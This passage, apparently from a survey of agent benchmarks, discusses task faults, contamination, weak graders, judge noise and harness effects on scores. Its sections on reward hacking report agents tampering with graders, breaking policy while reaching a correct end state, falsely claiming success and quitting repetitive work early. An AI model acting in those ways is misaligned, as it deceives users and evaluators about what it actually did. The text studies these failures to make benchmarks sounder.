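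This limitation is serious for multi-service tasks because an auditor that reads only the files can't tell whether a Notion token still works or whether last week's emails are still in the inbox. Tu and colleagues leave interactive tool use to future work and exclude agents whose actions have irreversible effects, such as sending email. An auditor for these tasks would need read access to the initial state, working credentials for a test account, and recordings of several runs.

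Removing the tasks that an auditor flags can also make its findings look more convincing than they are, because removing any group of tasks that agents usually fail raises the average score, whether or not the tasks are faulty. When Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks, scores rose by an average of 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Their auditor had read the agents' runs, so it could have been more likely to flag tasks that agents had failed. Wang and colleagues checked for this bias and found that the auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, so the bias is less likely to explain all of its findings.

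Automated audits are still cheap enough to run before every release. Auto Benchmark Audit costs about $0.60 per task, or about $65 for a benchmark of Toolathlon's size, whereas each round of human checking for Toolathlon took about five hours per task. Such an audit is best used to decide which tasks people should examine first, because letting it delete tasks automatically would remove some good ones and keep some that no agent can pass.

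## How can a task be passed without doing the work?

An agent can pass a task without doing the work by already knowing the answer, finding a published copy of it, satisfying a check that is too weak, or interfering with the grader. Only interference is clearly misconduct. A model that remembers a fact has done nothing wrong, and its user would be happy with the answer. But none of these passes is evidence that the agent can use the services, and a defence against one route does little against the others.

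### Answering from memory

The MCP-Atlas rule against tasks that a model can solve from memory is hard to enforce. In Scale AI's example of a typical task, the model must find the IPO prices of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google and calculate how far the lowest was below the highest. Amazon's price of $18 was the lowest, 79% below Google's $85. These prices have been public for decades, so a strong model could well answer without calling a tool.

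Private data is a better safeguard, as long as nobody can guess it. In the SpaceX task, a model may remember everything except the leading product type in the company's sales data, and anyone who reads a question about launching a car into space might guess "electric". The author could have asked for the number of units sold instead. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for designers, and one item is that the expected answer should be too complex to guess.

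The direct test is to give a model the request without tools and grade its answer as usual. A model would fail the Castleman task this way, because reciting the paper's title and abstract would give a coverage of only 0.4. The AssaultCube task would be easier to pass without tools, because its whole answer is two years and the difference between them.

Each task needs several attempts without tools, since a single pass may be luck. Nine passes in ten attempts suggest memory, while one suggests a guess. Later models are trained on more text, so it is best to repeat the test on every new model and report its tool-free score next to its normal one. If a model scored 75% with tools and 10% without, memory could explain roughly 10 of the 75 points at most.

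This defence requires someone to invent private records and keep them private, and a designer who deletes every task that a model can answer from memory also deletes many questions that people really ask. Answering from memory is mostly a problem for benchmarks that grade the final answer, because an agent can't use memory alone to complete an action such as creating a calendar event.

A designer can also check the record of a run to see where each fact came from. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, did this for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Their program sorts the values in a correct answer by whether they appear in the output of a command the agent ran, in material it read, in text it typed by hand, or nowhere. Of 84 recorded passes, only 19 (22.6%) cleared this check and three others. Failing did not always mean that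 the agent had skipped the work, because the other three checks look for scores that the grader doesn't reproduce, false claims of success, and results that change when the agent tries again.

A multi-service benchmark could require each fact behind an answer to appear in a tool result. The designer would have to trace those facts rather than the answer. In the AssaultCube task, the two years should appear in the results, but the seven-year difference won't, because the agent does the subtraction.

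### Finding published answers

Scale AI published 500 of the 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks with their claims and full reference trajectories, and holds back the other 500 to protect the leaderboard and prevent overfitting. The trajectories reveal more than the claims because they include what the tools returned. The SpaceX task is in the public half, so anyone can read the result of the query to the company's database. A model trained on the released file could therefore pass the task without querying that database, even though the data in it was private.

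Models that have seen the public answers should do better on the public half than on the held-out half. Scale AI lists scores for all 1,000 tasks and for the public 500, but not for the held-out tasks alone. Since the halves are equal in size, the missing score is easy to calculate:

held-out score = 2 × overall score − public score

The last two columns below come from this calculation and are not Scale AI's own results.

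| Model | All 1,000 | Public 500 | Held-out 500 (calculated) | Gap in points (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 79.4% | 71.2% | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.8% | −0.8 |
| o3-pro | 44.5% | 48.8% | 40.2% | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8% | 73.4% | 66.2% | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 73.0% | 67.6% | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5% | 62.0% | 57.0% | 5.0 |

GPT-5.5's gap of 8.2 points does not look like a sign of leaked answers when compared with o3-pro's. When Scale AI announced the release of the 500 tasks, it already had scores for o3-pro (listed there as o3), Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These four models could not have trained on the file before it was published, yet their gaps average 6.6 points. The other 16 models with both scores, most of them newer, average 5.3. If leaks had caused the gaps, the newer models would be expected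 to have the larger average.

More likely, the public tasks are somewhat easier, although Scale AI chose them to be representative. The public set may also contain fewer faulty tasks, which would have the same effect. GPT-5.5's gap is only 1.6 points larger than expected from the four older models, and each gap has a margin of error of five to six points. Kimi K2.5's result is odd but not alarming, since it is still just consistent with a true gap of five points.

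The comparison can't rule out every leak. Scale AI re-scored the models in April 2026, after the release, and several MCP-Atlas tools search or fetch web pages. An agent could therefore have found the published answers during its run, even if its model was older than the file. The recorded tool calls would show any search for pages containing the task's wording. A leak that raised a score by only two or three points would also be too small to see in this table.

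Keeping tasks private makes them harder to correct. Outsiders could notice the 11-hour walk from brunch to the museum only because that task is public. If the private half contains similar mistakes, Scale AI has to find them alone. The secrecy is also incomplete, because to test a commercial model, Scale AI has to send the private requests, though not the claims, to the company that runs it.

Changing the private data is an easier defence than writing new tasks. If the designer edits the sales records so that a different product type leads in February 2018, an agent that queries the database will still get the right answer, while one that learned the published answer will repeat it and be wrong. The designer then has to update the claims and the reference trajectory. This only works for facts the designer controls, so it can't protect a question about share prices.

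The test environment can also contain the answers. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying the official fixes from the project's history. In a multi-service benchmark, the equivalent might be a finished page that the task's author forgot to delete from Notion. Searching every service for the expected answer before a run would find most such leftovers.

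### Doing nothing, and other ways past a weak check

Some requests in τ-bench are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse. The grader then checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes this check.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that only returns empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than the program that couldn't look up a flight or read a rule. Unlike that program, a working agent can make the mistake of changing something.

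In November 2026, an agent could still pass some tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, without doing anything. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks. In 24 airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database. For 23 of these, nearly half of all the airline tasks, the grader doesn't require the agent to tell the customer anything either, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

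The maintainers have repaired many other faults. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says it has adopted a broad set of community fixes, and Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks in the τ³-bench release. The do-nothing flaw seems to have remained after these repairs, because Zhang and colleagues' test included banking tasks, which are new in the latest version. The benchmark's software can already use a model to judge whether the agent said the right thing, which would distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence, but no task counts that judgment towards the score.

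Others have published cleaned-up versions of τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) introduced τ-Bench Verified, and Princeton's leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, links to a subset that leaves out the 24 of 50 tasks with known faults, such as wrong answers, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Removing these tasks won't necessarily stop a silent agent from passing the rest.

Empty replies can also raise a score. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, that the original software treats an empty reply or a malformed tool call as an infrastructure error. It retries up to three times and then leaves the run out of the average. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks this way, but 28.7% when the team counted these errors as failures. Strong models rarely make such errors, so their scores changed much less.

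An empty reply doesn't prove that anything was broken, so it is safer to excuse a run only if the model provider or the server reported an error, and to publish the number of excused runs for each model.

The simplest way to pass a weak check is to do nothing, but an agent can also pass by doing only part of the work. In 33 more of the τ²-bench tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that the grader rejects an empty run but accepts at least one *near-miss*, a run that skips a required step or gets one argument slightly wrong. On those tasks, the grader rejects only 53% of near-misses on average. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent that prints the whole database passes 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks in the original τ-bench, because the grader only checks that the required text appears somewhere in the agent's messages.

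Model judges also make errors. Zhang and colleagues gave the MCP-Atlas judge altered answers to the 500 public tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it passed 40 tasks when the numbers were 6% off and failed 100 when they were 4% off. It also changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it read the same answer twice. Taking several votes per claim would reduce this noise but multiply the cost of judging.

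Sometimes an agent can pass a task because the environment is broken. In one Terminal-Bench task, a broken build left the grader with no correct answer to compare results with, and it accepted outputs that the repaired version rejects. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the task's pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

Another risk of simulated services is that a tool may report a change it never made. In MedAgentBench, a benchmark built on simulated health records, the software returns a success message for each write request, but no code changes the record. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, point out that the grader accepts this message as evidence. A pass therefore means that the agent sent the right request. The designers documented this simplification in their paper, but the agent isn't told. An agent that rereads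 the record to confirm the change will find the old data and may wrongly conclude that it made a mistake.

The team also checked 34 data-changing tools across four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. One is in the telecom part of τ²-bench, where a tool for adding mobile data is supposed to check that the customer's line is active. The programmers had disabled that check, so the tool also adds data to suspended lines. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this defect, so grading them would not have revealed it.

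Benchmark designers can guard against this by running deliberately bad agents before release. One does nothing, another prints everything it can read, and others follow the reference solution but leave out one step or change one value. All of them should fail. For tasks where the right response is to refuse, the grader should require the agent to give the reason. Designers can also pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one, such as a change to a ticket that does allow changes, and count the pair as solved only if the agent gets both right, so that an agent that does nothing scores zero.

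Stricter checks take more time and cause false failures. If the agent must give a reason, the checker again has to handle different wordings, and people have to review the near-misses. Terminal-Bench's official tests accepted 44 results that Zhang and colleagues had produced by cutting the reference solution short or altering its output. On inspection, 34 of these still met every requirement of the task, so tests strict enough to reject all 44 would have rejected correct work.

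### The right result, reached by breaking the rules

An agent can also reach the right end state but commit violations along the way that mean it should not pass. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this *corrupt success* in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench and had GPT-5 check the full transcripts for violations. A successful run still counted only if GPT-5 answered yes to six questions: whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it had done what it claimed, whether it reported the data accurately, whether it respected the user's wishes, and whether it answered the user's questions.

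| Model and domain | Reported success | Success without violations | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The share of corrupt successes ranges from 27% to 78%, a difference large enough to change how the models rank. Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on the retail tasks by the usual score but clearly loses when violations are counted. Reliability falls even further, with GPT-5's pass^4 on retail dropping from 58% to 24%.

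These figures include many errors other than broken rules. Mistral-Large-3 often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds in its messages while leaving the database correct. When the team read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain, forbidden actions made up 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the model. Most of the rest were false statements about the policy or the data. Telling a customer the wrong refund amount is a real failure, but a different kind from issuing a refund that the airline doesn't allow.

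The team confirmed about 94% to 95% of the violations that the judge reported in the airline tasks. But they reviewed only successful runs that the judge had flagged, so we don't know how many violations it missed. The judge was GPT-5, which also judged its own runs and had the lowest violation rate. It may follow rules better than the other two models, but a second judge from another company would have made the comparison more convincing.

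Penalising an agent for breaking a rule is fair only if the rule is clear. In his separate study of τ²-bench, Cao found seven airline tasks in which the policy can reasonably be read in more than one way. For example, the policy doesn't make clear whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy booking and then change the flights, as Claude Opus 4.5 did. In τ³-bench, the maintainers allowed this workaround in one task and forbade it in another, without changing the policy. A judge who has only the policy could call either choice a violation. One more sentence in the policy would have settled the question for both tasks and any later ones.

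Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking for side effects, which catches some corrupt successes without a judge. These checks need a list of harmless changes to ignore. Real software updates timestamps and marks messages as read without anyone asking, and a script that counts these changes as damage will fail good runs.

Side-effect checks still miss violations that leave no trace in the data, such as a refund issued before the customer agreed to it. The designer can sometimes fix this by requiring the agent to record the step. In one τ²-bench banking task, the agent has to verify a customer's identity and then record the verification with a tool call. When Zhang and colleagues removed only that call from a successful run, the grader rejected the result because the database no longer showed a verification. A shop's refund tool could similarly require the agent to log the customer's consent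 first. The agent could log consent that the customer never gave, so the grader would still have to compare the log with the conversation.

### Interfering with the grader

The most serious way is for the agent to change how its work is graded. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to find weaknesses in a benchmark and then try to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks of software engineering, web browsing, desktop work and similar skills. Nearly every task was exploitable on nine of them, while on AgentBench the share was below 90%. They reported 219 distinct flaws in total.

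The two design mistakes that enabled the most exploits were running the agent and the grader in the same environment and having the grader rely on output that the agent can influence. Either mistake usually affects every task, whereas many of the other flaws affect only one. Some exploits depend on leaked answers or weak checks instead of interference.

The audit measured what an agent could do, using a system that was looking for exploits. Ordinary agents sometimes exploit such flaws without being told to. Wang and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR, which saw this in more than 30% of its evaluation runs with o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is far from every run, so even when every task in a benchmark can be exploited, agents may have earned most of the scores by doing the work, though the score alone doesn't show which ones.

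Repairs worked well only on benchmarks with a sound basic design. One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero within three rounds on WebArena and OSWorld. Where the agent and the grader ran in the same process, patches could not separate them, and the designers would have to rebuild that part.

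None of the ten benchmarks in the audit is a multi-service benchmark built on MCP, so the percentages don't carry over to those. The most exposed ones run the agent's code alongside the tests. In MCP-Atlas, the judge reads only the final answer, and the agent has no part in running the grader. DynamicMCPBench scores a log the harness keeps. Toolathlon's scripts inspect the services after the run, which makes it more like WebArena and OSWorld, the two benchmarks the audit team could fully repair.

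The same kinds of flaw carry over to multi-service tasks. Many of these tasks give the agent a terminal, and a designer should assume that the agent can change any file it can reach, including one that a checking script later reads. In benchmarks with model judges, the agent writes part of what the judge reads and could use that text to try to influence the judge. Wang and colleagues rated this flaw as less severe than most, but their ten benchmarks relied mainly on scripts and tests, so it may matter more where a judge decides every task.

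The main defence is to keep the grader and the expected answers outside the agent's environment, and to start grading only after the agent has lost access. The grader should use its own credentials and read the data directly from the service, not from a file in the agent's workspace. This requires a second environment and more time per run, and some tasks produce only files, which the grader has to copy out and treat as untrusted. Removing the terminal would be simpler, but many real agents have one, and tasks such as grading students' programs need it.

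## What makes these tasks hard, and what do the scores predict?

Even when a task is fair and its grader is sound, an agent can fail because the task is long, or because the agent stops too early or never uses its tools. Published results suggest roughly how common each cause is, but the estimates depend on how a benchmark measures difficulty.

### Long chains and large jobs

Kamiński and colleagues grouped the tasks in DynamicMCPBench by the length of the tool-call chain each one requires. Averaged over 24 models, pass^3 was 39% on chains of one or two tools, 23% on three or four, and 13% on five or more.

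Completion rates will fall as chains get longer, even if no step is harder than the others. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 81% of two-step chains and 59% of five-step chains. Requiring three successes in a row widens the gap by lowering these rates to 53% and 21%.

The grader may add to the decline. A longer chain usually has more checkpoints, which gives the grader more chances to reject good work. Under replay, more calls also have to match the recording. The average is also weighted toward weak models, since most of the 24 are small.

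Scores also vary by task type, from about 14% in the hardest categories, which require an agent to choose among servers and combine several steps, to about 40% in the easiest, which test whether it can tell similar tools apart. These categories probably differ in chain length too, so task type and chain length may partly account for the same differences in score.

In Toolathlon, Li and colleagues instead measured a task's length by the average number of turns it took across all models, then split the tasks into three equal groups by length. Success was generally lower in the groups with more turns, but the middle and longest groups were about equally hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest group than on the middle one.

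The two results don't conflict, because the number of turns an agent takes can differ from the number of steps a task needs. If most agents give up on a hard task after ten turns, it is counted among the shorter tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that agents often finish before they have explored enough of the available data.

Two of the paper's examples show agents stopping early on repetitive work. In one task, the agent has to go through the code branches of more than ten developers and add the new work items to a Notion page. Claude Sonnet 4 finished with 91 rows in the table, but the script required 116. In another, the agent analyses the pop singles of the 1940s, with one sheet for each year. Grok Code Fast 1 finished 1940, told the user that the same steps would work for 1941 to 1949, and declared the task complete after using 66 of its 100 turns. Each agent had already completed at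 least one item like those it left out, so it could probably have done more.

Long tool results also make tasks harder. In about 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, at least one result was too long to show in full, such as the source of a large web page. The harness cuts such results at 100,000 characters and gives the agent a tool for paging through the rest. Most models succeeded less often in these runs, even though Li and colleagues describe many of the tasks as logically simple, such as comparing prices.

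Tool errors are harder to interpret. For most models, runs with an error succeeded less often than runs without one. But models that triggered more errors while running tools did not have clearly lower scores overall. Hard tasks may produce more errors for all models, and an agent can also learn how a tool works from an error message.

### Why did so many agents call no tools?

Bandi and colleagues used a language model to sort each failed MCP-Atlas run into one of four categories. *Tool usage* covers wrong tools, wrong arguments and missing calls. *Task understanding* covers stopping early and overlooking part of the request. *Response quality* covers wrong answers given after correct calls, and *logical errors* are mistakes in reasoning about the results.

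The published figures for 13 older models are shares of each model's failures. The table converts them to shares of all tasks, because shares of failures are hard to compare between a model that fails 38% of tasks and one that fails 97%.

| Model | Passed | Tool usage | Task understanding | Response quality | Logical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 17.9% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
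| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 28.3% | 18.9% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 60.8% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 5.3% | 3.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 makes fewer errors of every kind than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tool usage accounts for 48 of the 59 points between them. Bandi and colleagues conclude that failures shift to later stages of the work as models improve, but this is true only of each stage's share of the failures, not of the number of errors.

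The most common cause of failure was that the agent called no tools, which accounted for 36.0% of failures on average. Partial completion (25.8%) and wrong arguments (14.2%) were the next most common. The 13 models failed 68% of tasks on average, so in roughly a quarter of all attempts, agents failed without making a single call, even though they had been given a list of tools.

Scale AI and Bandi and colleagues both see this as a failure to recognise that tools are available, but the setup may have encouraged it. MCP-Atlas agents get no instructions on how to behave, whereas Li and colleagues tell Toolathlon agents to finish the task without help. A model trained mainly for conversation might answer from memory or ask the user a question, and in MCP-Atlas nobody replies. Empty responses from a provider may also explain some of these runs.

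On average, 36% of a model's failures involved no tools, but that share may not hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62.3% of tasks and had an average coverage of 78.5%. Even if all its passing answers were perfect, its failed answers must have averaged at least 43%. If 36% of those failures had involved no tools and earned nothing, the rest would have averaged at least 67%, which is implausibly close to the 75% needed to pass. Claude Opus 4.5 probably either skipped tools much less often than the average model or earned some credit by answering from memory.

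The best newer models now pass 88% of the tasks, and Scale AI's description still mentions no added instructions. This suggests that a request and a list of tools are enough to get a current model started. Older models may have been able to use the tools but failed to do so without being told to, in which case one sentence of instruction could have raised their scores considerably. Rerunning one of them with the sentence "Use the tools provided to find the answer" would be an easy way to check.

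The breakdown also has some problems. Bandi and colleagues call choosing the wrong tool the most common failure in the tool-usage category, but their detailed list has no entry for it. The shares of runs without tool calls in the five subject areas, from 24% in productivity to 42% in coding, average about 33%, not 36%. People agreed with the model's choice among the four categories only 78% of the time. A program could count exactly how many runs had no tool calls.

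### Tasks an agent can do and tasks it can't

Repeated attempts help separate lack of ability from bad luck. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass@1 on Toolathlon was 38.6%. If each attempt at every task had independently had that chance of success, the model would have solved 77% of tasks at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.614³) and only 6% all three times (0.386³). It actually solved 51.9% at least once (pass@3) and 20.4% all three times (pass^3). These two figures are much closer together, so its chance of success must have differed greatly between tasks.

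We can use the three scores to work out how many tasks the model solved once, twice or three times. We can do the same for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model with the highest score on ShellBench, using the results of Koc and colleagues.

| Successes in three attempts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Toolathlon | If all tasks were equally hard | GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
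| None | 48.1% | 23.1% | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 8.3% | 43.7% | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Two | 23.1% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 20.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never solved 52 of the 108 tasks and solved only 9 exactly once, so when it solved a task at all, it usually did so at least twice. GPT-6 Astra's results are even more divided. In about three-quarters of its groups of attempts, either every attempt passed or every attempt failed.

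Most of the score reflects which tasks an agent can do rather than luck. Retrying a task helps less than you would expect from pass@1, because the second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. Some tasks with no successes may be faulty rather than too hard for the agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was inconsistent on 31% of its tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 26% of its groups. Some of this inconsistency may come from ShellBench's grader, a language model that judged each run only once. In DynamicMCPBench, pass@1 exceeds pass^3 by only 7 to 8 points for the strongest models, compared with 18 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Toolathlon. Replay may explain part of this difference because it removes the variation that live services add between attempts.

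### How fast the scores rise

Under the scoring method that Scale AI adopted in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, passes 69.8% of MCP-Atlas tasks, and Muse Spark 1.1, the top model as of late October 2026, passes 88.1%.

| Model | Pass rate in October 2026 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | ±1.95 |
| Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | ±2.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | ±2.10 |
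| Qwen3.8 | 84.5% | ±2.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% | ±2.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | ±2.40 |

The best models are now hard to separate on MCP-Atlas. Scale AI ranks one model below another only if their margins of error don't overlap, so the top five share first place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8, with gains in areas including long office-type work, but the two models' MCP-Atlas scores are less than four points apart.

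Faulty tasks also make up a larger share of failures as scores rise. If 5% of the tasks were impossible, they would have made up 13% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures in the original results, but they would make up 42% of Muse Spark 1.1's. A designer who wants to know what the best agents still can't do therefore has to check the tasks first.

### Why the best score on ShellBench is only 62.5%

ShellBench appeared in November 2026 with 12 models, and Koc and colleagues extended it to 19 models and 84,600 attempts in December. GPT-6 Astra leads with 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%.

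ShellBench and MCP-Atlas have different rules for passing, so comparing their scores doesn't by itself show that everyday tasks are much harder than those in MCP-Atlas. ShellBench's rubric-graded tasks have a median of 7.5 criteria, and an agent must meet all of them. In MCP-Atlas, an agent can miss one claim in five and still pass.

An agent that gets each item right 94% of the time, independently, would pass about 63% of tasks with 7.5 criteria under ShellBench's rule, almost exactly the best model's score. The same agent would pass about 97% of MCP-Atlas tasks with five claims. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows that the pass rule alone could produce a gap this large.

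A single demanding criterion can largely determine a task's pass rate. In the dinner task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because the agent didn't name the files that supported its choice. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. These failures are fair because the user asks for the decisive files, but they are weak evidence of whether agents can resolve conflicting records. Of the 100 tasks, 77 have at least one criterion of this kind.

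More than half of the criteria concern safety, such as not revealing private information in a reply, but they lower the overall score by only 5.4 percentage points. Agents met every correctness criterion in 48.3% of attempts and every criterion of both kinds in 42.9%, so about one in nine correct results broke a safety requirement.

The judge's errors are another reason for caution. Koc and colleagues had people assess a sample of single criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Under an all-or-nothing rule, one wrong fail is enough to reject a good run. If wrong passes were independent, more than a third of passing runs would contain at least one criterion that a person would have failed. Wrong passes probably cluster in certain tasks, which would make the share smaller, but nobody compared the judge with people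 on whole tasks.

The choice of tasks may also have affected the ranking. The automatic review that screened tasks for difficulty and fairness used trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. If the review tended to keep tasks that these two models failed, both would score lower than on an unscreened set.

### The harness is part of the score

Koc and colleagues ran nearly every model in five harnesses. Across all models, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of harness. Within one harness, the best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart, while a single model's scores typically varied by 8.3 points across harnesses. Among the five best models, the choice of harness mattered slightly more, with gaps of 9.6 points between harnesses and 7.9 between models.

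| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about four points in Pi, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost eight in Claude Code, so a team that tested in only one harness would choose a different model depending on which one it used. Each harness has its own instructions, tools and software, and the experiment changed them all at once, so it can't show which of them matters. Koc and colleagues also warn that picking the five best models after seeing the scores makes the gap between models look small.

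The amount of reasoning the tester requests can matter even more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 48.9% at its highest, and 18 of the 19 models improved. On Toolathlon a year earlier, GPT-5 had gained nothing from a higher setting (30.6% by default and 29.0% on high). A published score is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will perform at another setting.

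### Does a good score on one benchmark predict anything else?

A modest requirement is that one benchmark should predict the results of another. Five models appear in the original results of both MCP-Atlas and Toolathlon:

| Model | MCP-Atlas | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8% | 10.5% |
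| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |

The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, except for the first two, which are almost tied on MCP-Atlas. This agreement is encouraging because one benchmark grades answers and the other grades the state of the services. Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on both. Li and colleagues observed that it tends to overlook requirements or give up early, which would hurt it under either grading method.

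The benchmarks' results agree closely enough to rank models only when the models differ greatly. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 24 points on MCPMark, nine on MCP-Atlas, and less than one on Toolathlon. Someone choosing between two similar models could reach a different decision with each benchmark.

Recent results are harder to compare because the newest models on the two leaderboards differ. Scores for related models suggest that models with similar results on MCP-Atlas can differ widely on other benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 and Inkling-small score between 79.2% and 87.2%. On ShellBench, at their highest settings, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 63.5%, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Inkling 2 Small score about 43%. This comparison is only suggestive because the models are different versions and possibly different sizes.

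Agreement between benchmarks is not evidence that they predict how well agents do real work, because the benchmarks can share a flaw, such as a user who never answers questions. A direct test would rank agents that people already use by benchmark score, then compare that ranking with how often users accept, correct or redo the agents' work. ShellBench is closer to real use than most benchmarks because its situations come from real requests, but its scores still measure whether an agent satisfied a rubric.

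A pass rate also gives every failure the same weight, however serious it is. A user whose assistant picks the right restaurant but leaves out a file name can ask for the name in a second message. In another ShellBench task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a criterion that required the plan to account for picking up a child from school. Koc and colleagues point out that an answer can fail this criterion by omission and that no child was left waiting, and they acknowledge that they don't measure how severe a failure would be. Someone deciding what to delegate needs to know the severity as much as the pass rate. An agent that fails four times in ten may still save time if its mistakes are easy to see and correct, while one that fails once in ten may not be worth using for payments.
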